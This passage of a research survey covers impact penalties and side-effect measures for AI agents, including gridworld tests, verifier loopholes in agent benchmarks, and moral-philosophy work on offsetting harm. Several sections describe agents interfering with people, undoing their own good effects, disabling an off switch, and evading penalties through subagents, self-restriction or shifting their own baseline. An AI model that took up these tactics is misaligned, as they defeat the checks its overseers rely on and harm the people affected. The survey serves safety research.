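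The penalty's weight is hard to set. Turner and colleagues scale their penalty so that a weight above 1 always stops the system from finishing its task, because finishing ends the episode and rules out everything else the system could have done. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that a designer who starts high and lowers the weight in steps skips over it.

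### Measuring distance by lost options

The simplest distance measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps on the best route from state x to state y, and let the reachability R(x; y) be the expected value of γ^N, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the system can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability distance between the current state s_t and the baseline state s′_t is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). Any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty of 1, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

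Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It takes every possible state s and measures how much harder that state has become to reach:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)},

where S is the set of all states. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is intact. Breaking a hundred rules out many more, so it costs more.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions. For each one, it compares the most reward the system could still earn after acting with the most it could earn after doing nothing, then adds up the differences. The reward functions need not be related to what people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and report that five were enough. Their measure also counts gains in ability as impact, because a system facing shutdown would keep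 more of its abilities by hiding from its operators, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

None of these distances refers to anyone's welfare, which makes them attractive but also limits how well they can stand in for harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The controller will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values.

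### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and distance on several small worlds. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is the behaviour they wanted and 0 is the behaviour the test was designed to expose. The agent could not observe its score.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent knocked the dish off. The sushi was uneaten at the start, and eating it rules out every later state that contains it. The agent therefore prevented the meal to avoid a penalty,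 which is an example of interference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

Unreachability passed the same test, but only by accident. The layout makes it impossible to restore the starting state whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and does not affect behaviour. Krakovna later described this as an artefact of the gridworld.

In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An agent penalized using the inaction baseline with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0. It took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

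Offsetting is when an agent undoes its own effects. The penalty encourages this because the vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and 18 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety loses 18 points. One that puts it back and lets it break four steps later loses about 4, and both keep the 50 points for the rescue.

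| World | Behaviour the test exposes | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the sushi away | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0 | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase | Putting the vase back | All do well | Most versions fail | All do well |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Unreachability scores 0, the others near 1 | Unreachability scores 0, the others near 1 | Unreachability scores 0, the others near 1 |

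The harm formulas in earlier sections would not have produced the Vase result, because they count an improvement over inaction as a benefit, so a system gains nothing by undoing it. The offsetting comes from combining the inaction baseline with a distance that treats an improvement like any other change. A distance that counts only lost options can still lead to offsetting, because a world with a broken vase takes a few steps longer to reach once the vase is safe. The rescue carries no penalty only if the distance ignores such delays.

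For this reason, relative reachability without discounting, when it counted only losses, was the one inaction-based penalty that clearly passed all three tests in the table. But it failed a fourth test, in which the agent can disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the measures that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch, as Turner and colleagues had feared.

The high scores probably overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty in each world, the team tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights worked, but a score of 1 may depend on a weight that a designer could not identify without the hidden score. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in worlds about this small.

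### Why the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects

The stepwise baseline did well on the sushi and vase tasks because it compares only the system's latest action with doing nothing. If the system does nothing, the belt moves the sushi along, so the system gains nothing by stopping it. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the system is penalized for the rescue only once.

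A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can miss delayed effects. Suppose an infusion controller gives an overdose that takes half an hour to lower the patient's blood pressure. Just after the dose, the patient looks the same as one who did not receive it. When the pressure collapses, the comparison is with a patient whose controller did nothing in the last second. That patient also received the overdose and collapses too, so the overdose is never penalized. A system might even delay effects on purpose to avoid the penalty.

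Inaction rollouts are the standard way to penalize delayed effects. After each action, a model simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, assuming the system does nothing further. If a controller gives a patient an overdose, the patient later collapses in the first simulation but not the second, so the controller is penalized when it gives the dose. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones, so effects count however late they occur.

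A rollout can greatly change the penalty for disabling an off switch. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the system shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Without a rollout, disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because a system that waits one step could still disable it at the next. With a rollout, the comparison is with actual shutdown, so the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 that they used. Their version without rollouts failed this test.

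But a rollout in which the system never acts again is an odd forecast of its behavior. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation it cannot prepare for its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the real agent would have avoided. They suggest simulating the system's own policy instead.

Nor do rollouts solve the problem of the car that crashes whenever it does nothing.

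### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes a case that rollouts cannot fix. An agent going to the shop must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout correctly predicts the break. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce this penalty, because once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default. If the distance measure counts changes of every kind, closing the door incurs a second penalty for altering that default. The agent therefore leaves the door open, and the vase breaks. The ordinary inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because it compares the world with one in which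 the agent stayed at home and the vase survived.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case it is desirable. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive both to close the door and to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the stepwise baseline removes both incentives. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had originally concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but had since changed her mind and did not have a good answer for what should replace it.

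Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the effect relates to the task. The agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but should leave the vase intact because that was the point of the rescue. They suggest that a designer with a causal graph of the environment could use it to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and could let the system offset everything else. They have no such method for tasks without a distinct goal, such as keeping a factory running.

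In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) think that some short-term offsetting is desirable but that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. As a compromise, they propose that the system choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The system then has a reason to offset its effects during that period, for example by closing a door it opened, but no reason to undo them afterwards. The comparison still misses effects that appear only after the period ends.

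Krakovna's preferred fix is to change the reward. If the agent in the Vase world earned points for every step on which the vase was intact, rather than only once for picking it up, it would lose more points by putting the vase back than it would gain. She described the original reward as badly designed. In the first version, the agent repeatedly put the vase back and took it off again to collect more points, until she changed the layout to prevent this.

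Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the system ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for maintaining. They add that many tasks give reward bit by bit and have no moment of completion, and that a system that still receives reward after the work is done has a reason to resist shutdown. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, said that someone who asks for a cure for cancer wants the longer lives that follow from it, and that it would be very hard to include every such consequence in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem.

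### Rewarding future tasks

The 2020 paper also tries to derive an impact measure from a reason for caring about side effects, that people may later want to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The system therefore gets extra reward for being able to carry out future tasks, averaged over all possible future tasks. A task that is N steps from completion contributes γ^N.

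By itself, this reward causes interference. If a person is about to eat the food, future tasks that involve the food will become impossible, so the system does better by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Let π′ be a baseline policy, such as always doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero. There is an interference incentive if some other policy π collects more of the extra reward from the start than π′ does:

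W_π(s_0) > W_π′(s_0).

In other words, a system with no task should have nothing to gain by acting.

To meet this condition, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. If the real system is n steps from a goal and the reference agent is n′ steps from it, the goal contributes γ^max(n, n′), so the system has to wait for whichever of them is slower. If γ is 0.9 and the reference agent is five steps away, a system two steps away gets 0.59, the same as if it were five steps away, and a system eight steps away gets 0.43. When the person has eaten the food in the baseline, the reference agent can never reach a goal that involves the food. That goal contributes nothing, so the system has no incentive to save the food.

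In a deterministic world, the method provably creates no incentive to interfere, because the system can at best match the reference agent on every goal, and doing nothing always matches it. In such worlds, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

The experiments agree with the proof. The exact version of the method interfered with the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. A neural network that estimates the same reward reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, but it did less well on side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the network still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent that had no penalty.

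The proof does not extend to random environments. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a person will walk in and eat the sushi. If the person would have come, the system should leave the sushi for them; otherwise, it should not destroy it. Averaging over the two cases gives the wrong comparison for both. Krakovna tentatively proposes using the same random numbers for the real and reference runs, which corresponds to holding the unobserved factor U fixed in a structural causal model. She said on AXRP that this works in a simulator, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

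Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues say it represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and serves only to filter out outcomes the system did not cause. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy, so the two views conflict when doing nothing is unsafe.

### Checkers for computer-using agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to language models that operate software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to such agents and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. The designer must still choose the baseline action.

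Benchmarks for these agents need a simpler comparison. Their checkers inspect the stored data after a run to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was, so the implicit baseline is the starting state plus the requested change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the checkers for AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which sets office tasks in a web browser, detect other changes. Abrich took correct runs, added an unrequested change by hand, confirmed from the stored data that it had taken effect, and ran the official checker.

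One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests, but a run that sent the last one twice also passed because the tests matched requests to coworkers without counting the requests. Repeating the last action changed the data again in 15 of the 48 tasks in the audit, and the tests accepted 6 of those runs. Adding a check on the number of new records caught all 6 and still passed the correct runs.

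To guard against extra changes, WorkArena runs a script in the web page that sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Checking after every field caught most kinds of extra entry, but it missed all 8 runs in which the extra field was the last one filled and held text or a link to another record.

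These faults lie in how the checkers measure distance. They are not interference or offsetting, which Abrich did not test for. The dinner test resembles the unreachability penalty, which is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

Interference is unlikely under the test conditions because every run begins from a reset state, and the WorkArena system allowed only one run at a time. If only the agent changes the data, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. In a real office, colleagues edit the same records while the agent works. A checker that attributed every difference from the starting state to the agent would fail it for its colleagues' edits, and an agent trained with that checker would have a reason to block or reverse those edits, much as in the Sushi world.

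Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so his figures do not show how often agents make such changes. He also runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions. His findings still matter for training because three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests. Those methods report using 90 tasks, the size of a set that includes the dinner task, so the duplicate request would earn full reward. In AppWorld's published test runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call, but all 29 failed, so no agent gained from it.

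Abrich suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one, as the τ-bench benchmark already does. This would have caught every extra change he confirmed. It would also handle the two cases where the inaction and stepwise baselines disagree, because the expected state would have the rescued vase intact and the front door closed. The checker would have to ignore fields that change by themselves, such as timestamps, just as a starting-state penalty has to ignore the moving hands of a clock. The larger drawback is that somebody must write down the expected state for each task, including every acceptable variant, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

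## How an AI system can shift its own baseline

When a benchmark designer writes down the expected final state of a task, the baseline is fixed before the system starts. But if a model computes the baseline while the system is running, the baseline can depend on what the system has already done. The system can then score better either by improving the outcome or by making the baseline worse.

### Making the alternative worse

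The infusion patient would have ended at 0.3 if the controller had never given the drug. Suppose the first dose weakens the patient's resistance to the illness, so that stopping after it would leave them at 0.1. The controller continues at a low dose and the patient ends at 0.2, which is 0.1 better than if it had stopped after the first dose but 0.1 worse than if it had never started.

The first dose also loosens any limit on harm. Before that dose, the property "W is at least what doing nothing from now on would give" ruled out every outcome below 0.3, but afterwards it rules out only those below 0.1. A controller rewarded for the benefit it provides has an incentive to cause the dependence. The usual dose originally brought the patient to 0.5, a benefit of 0.2 over no drug. If a dependent patient still reaches 0.5 on that dose but would fall to 0.1 without it, the measured benefit doubles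 to 0.4, though the patient is no better off.

Checking every step can catch this. Let V_k be the patient's final welfare if the controller acts for k steps and then stops for good. In the low-dose case, V_0 = 0.3, V_1 = 0.1 and V_2 = 0.2. The first step changes welfare by −0.2 compared with stopping just before it, so a verifier that requires every step to be harmless rejects the first dose. The second step changes welfare by +0.1 on the same comparison. The two changes add up to V_2 − V_0 = −0.1, the loss against the baseline fixed at the start.

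The verifier misses the loss if its world model does not predict the dependence, or if checking begins only after the first dose. It can also miss the dependence if it forecasts the future by simulating the system's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The treatment continues in that simulation, so the patient never goes through withdrawal.

### Dependence and commitments

People can become dependent on a system without any single step doing harm. Once the hospital no longer employs a night nurse, for example, switching the controller off might leave patients at 0.1. If switching off is the baseline, almost nothing the controller does counts as harm. If continued treatment is the default, switching off counts as a harm of 0.4, and a system that must never do harm could not shut itself down.

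An AI system can move its baseline in either direction by making commitments. For example, it could set a timer that cuts off a drug at midnight unless it intervenes. From then on, each intervention counts as a benefit compared with doing nothing.

A promise to help can raise the baseline instead. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) illustrate this with a polluted river. In Berkey's version, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, people living downstream pay a man to remove 100 units of a toxin. He removes them, then takes out a motorboat that releases 100 units, enough to cause one expected cancer death. The river would have held the same amount of toxin if he had done neither, so he has imposed no risk by the Standard Baseline, which leaves out everything he did. But he already owed the residents the extraction, so the Moralized Baseline includes it and leaves out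 only the boat trip. Against that baseline, he has added one expected death.

Similarly, if a manufacturer has promised to keep patients at 0.5, a controller that leaves a patient at 0.4 falls short by 0.1, even though the patient would have ended at 0.3 without the controller. A verifier needs a list of the promises in force to check this. A system that loses reward for breaking promises also has a reason not to make any.

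### Restricting its own options

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, penalises a system for changing how much reward it could earn for other goals. Suppose one of those goals is to press a button on a control panel, and a warehouse robot has to pass the panel to make a delivery. Each step towards the panel makes the button easier to reach, which adds to the penalty even though the robot has no reason to press it. If the robot can first disable its ability to turn towards the panel, it may be penalised once for that and then pass the panel without further penalty.

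A system is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. The robot fits this description, although it would never have made the choice it rules out. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) concludes that the inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not because the stepwise baseline resets at every step.

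With a starting-state or inaction baseline, nothing the agent does affects the baseline state. If the distance between two states doesn't depend on the agent's available actions, the penalty depends only on the current state and the baseline state at that time, plus the previous state if the baseline is stepwise. The penalty is then an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises a fixed reward function has nothing to gain by restricting its later actions. But if the distance is measured by attainable utility, removing an action changes the distance, so the agent can gain by restricting its later actions under all three baselines.

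Armstrong adds that this distinction partly depends on how an engineer describes the system. The disabled robot can be described as having lost an action or as having entered a state in which "turn left" has the same effect as "stand still". Under the second description, the set of actions never changes, so the robot counts as time-consistent, even though redescribing it does not change its behavior.

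An AI system can also change a verdict of harm by removing its own options. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the self-driving car strictly harmed Bob only if alerting him was an option. A car that had disabled its own alert earlier in the journey would therefore not count as strictly harming him at the moment of the crash. The specification has to cover the earlier act of disabling the alert as well.

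### Handing the work to a subagent

Armstrong has also argued that an agent can evade an impact penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to do the work. The stepwise baseline is the most vulnerable, because the original agent can choose to do nothing from then on once the subagent is running. Its behaviour then matches the baseline, so the penalty is 0 whatever the subagent does.

Building the subagent may still incur a penalty. But if the penalty measures only the original agent's abilities, the agent can design the subagent to keep those abilities the same. For example, the subagent could hinder the original agent just enough to cancel any advantage it would otherwise give.

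An inaction baseline is harder to evade, because it is a world in which the subagent never existed. If the subagent breaks a vase, the vase is still intact in the baseline. A penalty on lost options also keeps much of its effect, since the original agent has to preserve its own abilities. But a penalty on gaining power largely fails, because the subagent can become powerful while the original agent stays weak.

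| Baseline | Can the system's earlier steps move it? | Does self-restriction reduce the penalty? | Does a subagent evade the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | It can, if the distance measures the agent's abilities | Mainly where the penalty limits gains in ability |
| Inaction | No | It can, if the distance measures the agent's abilities | Mainly where the penalty limits gains in ability |
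| Stepwise inaction | Yes | It can, if the distance measures the agent's abilities | Yes, once the subagent is running |

A harm test based on people's welfare avoids the loophole in tests based on abilities. If a controller starts a second pump that poisons the patient, the patient is still alive in the inaction baseline. But the verifier must predict what the second pump will do to reject the plan in advance, and this would be much harder if the subagent were as capable as the system that built it.

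### Undoing a harm and paying for it

Even with a fixed baseline, a system can do harm and still pass a harm test by providing enough benefit elsewhere. The agent that put the rescued vase back on the belt was offsetting by reversing an effect. In moral philosophy, "offsetting" often also includes compensating for a harm.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson distinguish several cases that a single total of harms and benefits would treat as the same. In each, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her but has still harmed her. If he instead gives money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he benefits other people but not Gemma.

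In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster uses the term "offsetting" only for cases where the bad action still does harm when paired with the good one. Dropping a child off at soccer practice would be wrong if the parent never came back, but once the parent collects the child, there is no harm to offset. Foerster also separates two claims that a good deed might support: that the bad action is no longer wrong, and that the person is no worse morally for having done both. A safety specification is closer to the first claim because it has to define which courses of action are acceptable.

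The difference shows up as soon as a verifier checks more than one person. Suppose two patients would each end at 0.3 without treatment, and the controller diverts drug from one to the other:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Controller's plan | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The diverted drug is a dose that Patient 1 now depends on. The plan keeps total welfare 0.2 above what no drug would have given, but it fails to keep each patient's welfare at or above that baseline, because Patient 1 loses 0.2. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues falls between these two requirements. The plan scores above no treatment only if the benefit of 0.4 exceeds (1 + λ) × 0.2, so λ must be below 1. But with enough beneficiaries, the benefits can outweigh the penalty for any finite λ, as in the judge's case.

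Most people would reject this trade in some cases. John and colleagues imagine Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety improvements that prevent at least as many deaths. They argue that any moral theory that permits such offsetting must either let people offset any wrong, however serious, or draw an implausibly sharp line between wrongs that can be offset and those that cannot.

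Whether a moral theory permits offsetting can depend on what the person would otherwise have done. In Foerster's main example, Jeff eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities. He calculates that the money will prevent as much harm as his meat-eating causes. If he gave up meat, he would stop giving the extra money. A consequentialist who compares Jeff's conduct with what he would do instead can permit it, but one who compares it with the best he could do cannot, because he could give the money and also not eat meat.

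A system can also influence its own baseline through its policy. If a controller's policy is to treat Patient 2 only when it can take drug from Patient 1, not taking the drug would leave Patient 2 untreated. A verifier that treats this policy as fixed will count Patient 2's recovery as a benefit of harming Patient 1. The verifier can avoid this error by including the option of treating Patient 2 with drug from elsewhere, if the hospital has any.

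### Outcomes and prospects

A requirement that applies to each person can concern either their actual outcome or their expected welfare beforehand. Suppose the two patients depend equally on the drug and the controller tosses a coin to decide which one loses it. Each patient then has an expected welfare of 0.4, above 0.3, so the plan passes a test based on expected welfare. It fails a test based on outcomes, because one patient loses the drug whichever way the coin falls.

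Philosophers disagree about this in the case of carbon offsetting. John and colleagues point out that weather is chaotic, so releasing carbon in one place and capturing it in another changes where and when storms strike decades later. Some people will suffer who otherwise would not have, even if total carbon stays the same. John and colleagues therefore put carbon offsetting in the same category as Marvin's donation.

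In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply to a similar objection with the example of a lottery. A ball drawn from a bag will decide who suffers a harm, and somebody shakes the bag just before the draw. This probably changes who is harmed, but it does not make anyone more likely to be harmed. They compare shaking the bag to the case of Meg, who releases toxin into a river while boating and extracts the same amount from it. Greg pollutes the same river but runs his extractor in a different one, so he worsens the prospects of one population and improves those of another. It is unclear how the second group's gain could justify the risk to the first.

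Timing also matters, because people are exposed to extra risk if the extraction comes later than the pollution. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that a lifetime of unoffset emissions costs about six months of human life in total. If offsetting takes effect a year later on average, and emissions would otherwise stay in the atmosphere for 1,000 years, the expected loss falls to about four hours. They think ordinary convenience might justify a risk that small.

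The result of a test based on prospects depends on what information the system has. If the controller reads the patients' records and learns which patient would lose from the plan, the plan worsens that patient's prospects and fails, but it may pass if the controller never reads the records. Barry and Cullity use the probabilities supported by evidence that an agent could reasonably be required to know, which would prevent the controller from passing the test by deliberately remaining ignorant. A specification would have to define which evidence that includes.

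### Credit for stopping someone else

A system might also claim a benefit because it prevented another party from doing the same damage. In one of Barry and Cullity's cases, a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip that would have released 100 units of toxin into a river, then takes an equally polluting trip himself. The river is no worse than if he had done neither. Barry and Cullity think he still acted impermissibly, and propose an Attributional Baseline that leaves out both his actions and the trip he prevented. Relative to that baseline, he has added one expected death.

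This baseline would also classify the drone's bombing of refugees as harm, even though rebels were about to kill them. The baseline excludes both the drone's attack and the rebels', so the refugees survive in it.

Berkey objects that the Attributional Baseline can prohibit the option that is best for the people at risk. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater has $100 to spend. Removing toxin costs $1 a unit, and Ned will cancel his trip for $50.

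| What the boater does | Toxin left in the river | Verdict against the Attributional Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units for $100 | 1,100 | Permissible |
| Pays Ned $50 and extracts 50 units for $50 | 1,050 | Impermissible |

The total is higher in the first row because Ned still goes boating. But the boater has removed all of his own toxin, so the baseline permits his conduct. In the second row, the boater has removed only half of his own toxin and gets no credit for stopping Ned. Berkey suggests instead that the boater must spend at least the cost of removing all of his own pollution, in whatever way reduces the total risk most. An AI system could apply this rule only where it had a price for undoing the damage, and it would not have one for a death.

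### What the remedies cost

Engineers can stop a system from moving its baseline by setting the baseline to a fixed number before deployment, but the number may go out of date. Suppose they set the no-drug outcome at 0.3, and better nursing later raises the actual no-drug outcome to 0.5. A controller that brings patients down to 0.4 still passes, even though they would have done better without the drug. If the illness becomes more severe instead, even the best controller may fail, as in the drought.

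Engineers could instead keep updating an estimate of what would have happened if the hospital had never installed the controller. The controller cannot change the true answer, but the estimate gets harder to make every year, because the hypothetical hospital would have kept its nurses and perhaps bought other equipment. Software updates can also defeat this remedy if each new version starts with a new baseline, because the new version is then judged against conditions that include any dependence the old version created.

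Another remedy is a baseline policy that other people set, such as a hospital's written protocol for nurses. The controller cannot rewrite the protocol, but it can change the patient it applies to. A nurse would have brought the original patient to 0.7. If dependence lowers the patient's outcome by 0.2 under any treatment, a nurse who took over now would achieve only 0.5. To prevent this shift, the model has to apply the protocol to the patient as they were before the controller's first action. The hospital must also avoid revising the protocol based on results that the controller has influenced.

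Limits on harm to each person stop a system from offsetting one patient's loss with another's gain. When a plan affects many people, these limits may rule out almost everything the system could do. If a plan affects 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of ending up worse off, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. The limits also allow the system to injure someone and then compensate them, unless they apply separately to health, money and other parts of life. And if stopping treatment is still the baseline, the limits don't prevent patients from becoming dependent on treatment, one after another.

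### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's incentive to influence parts of the world where influence is dangerous. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs might be.

The agent chooses its action a to maximise

U(a, Z_ā),

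where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate part of the world would have developed after a default action ā. The agent gets credit for what it achieves by other routes, but not for anything it achieves by changing Z. In a causal diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control Z can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the action through Z to the reward. The method cuts that path in the model used for training.

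In the simplest test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

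If the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, because the calculation restarts from the person's current position. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as useful flexibility. But a change the agent has already made also becomes part of the next comparison, as with a stepwise baseline.

For the infusion controller, the delicate state could be the patient's dependence on the drug. Training would calculate the benefit of treatment as if dependence had developed under the nurses' protocol, so the controller could not raise its reward by making the patient more dependent. But it would also have no reason to avoid increasing dependence by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad.

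Their second experiment, which lacks that stability, simulates a recommendation service whose users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in them, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. It did not stop the drift, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some.

The method also needs a default, for which Farquhar and colleagues prefer a trustworthy policy whose effects the designer can simulate. They suggest two rougher substitutes, which are a rule for how the delicate state normally changes or holding that state fixed. Experiments alone cannot generally determine the path-specific effect beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to draw the causal diagram, observe things such as beliefs at least in part, and make the moral choice of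 which parts of the world count as delicate.

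## Checking claims about what would have happened

Farquhar and colleagues needed a simulator or extra assumptions because experiments alone could not determine the effect they wanted to remove. Most of the harm tests in earlier sections have a simpler version of this problem, because they compare two outcomes and nobody observes both.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the theory of structural causal models, sorts causal questions into three levels:

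1. Association: do patients who take the drug survive more often than patients who don't? Hospital records can answer this.
2. Intervention: how many patients would survive if doctors gave the drug to everybody? Records can mislead here, because doctors may have given the drug mainly to the sickest. A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide who gets it.
3. Counterfactual: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have survived without it?

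Answers at one level do not generally determine the answers at the next. Researchers in a trial either treat a patient or don't, so they see only one of the two outcomes. They cannot try both in turn if the patient dies during the first course, and a patient who survives begins the second in a different condition. In the infusion example, we could calculate the untreated outcome only because we had assumed an exact equation for the patient's welfare.

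### How much harm fits the trial data

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on a treatment. Every patient belongs to one of four groups, with these shares:

- s survive either way;
- b survive only if treated;
- h survive only if untreated, so the treatment harms them;
- d die either way.

The trial gives s + h = 0.5 and s + b = 0.8, and all four shares add up to 1. Solving for everything in terms of h gives

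s = 0.5 − h, b = 0.3 + h, d = 0.2 − h.

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. In other words, everyone the treatment harms must be among the 20% who die on it. If a share p₀ survives untreated and p₁ survives treated, the general formula is

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

Both treatments from the earlier example fit these data, treatment 1 with an h of 0 and treatment 2 with an h of 0.1. For each additional patient a treatment kills, it saves one more, so the survival rate stays at 80%. A larger trial would measure the 80% more precisely but would not narrow the range.

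We can infer even less from the data about a particular patient. If a patient dies on the treatment, the probability that they would have survived without it is h/0.2, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A court could not use these survival rates to decide whether the treatment more likely than not caused the death.

### Narrowing the range

Bounds are sharp if every value between them fits the data, so narrowing them takes more information or another assumption. In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Nathan Kallus derived sharp bounds on the share of people harmed. According to Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025), also using facts about each patient recorded before treatment can tighten such bounds.

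For example, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal halves, and 90% of one half would survive untreated but only 10% of the other. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, and the allergy is unrelated to the test result, so 80% survive in each half. In the healthier half, survival falls from 90% to 80%, so the treatment must harm at least 10% of these patients, and it harms at most 20%. In the sicker half, it harms between 0 and 10%. Overall, treatment 2 harms between 5% and 15% of patients, so it must harm somebody. The same calculation for treatment 1 gives a range of 0 to 7%.

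This method assumes only that the trial was sound, but it needs a test that predicts who would survive untreated. Sawant and Stensrud warn that extra facts about patients do not guarantee an exact answer, and they expect less improvement when outcomes are continuous.

Other researchers assume that patients who would do well untreated also tend to do well when treated. In the original trial, h is 0.2 if the treated and untreated outcomes are as negatively correlated as the survival rates allow, 0.1 if they are independent, and 0 if they are as positively correlated as possible. A positive correlation is plausible, since healthier people often do better with or without treatment. But researchers can't test it directly, because they never observe both outcomes for the same patient.

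Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, make a different assumption. They study systems that require an expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, to choose an answer from a shortlist the system provides. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist.

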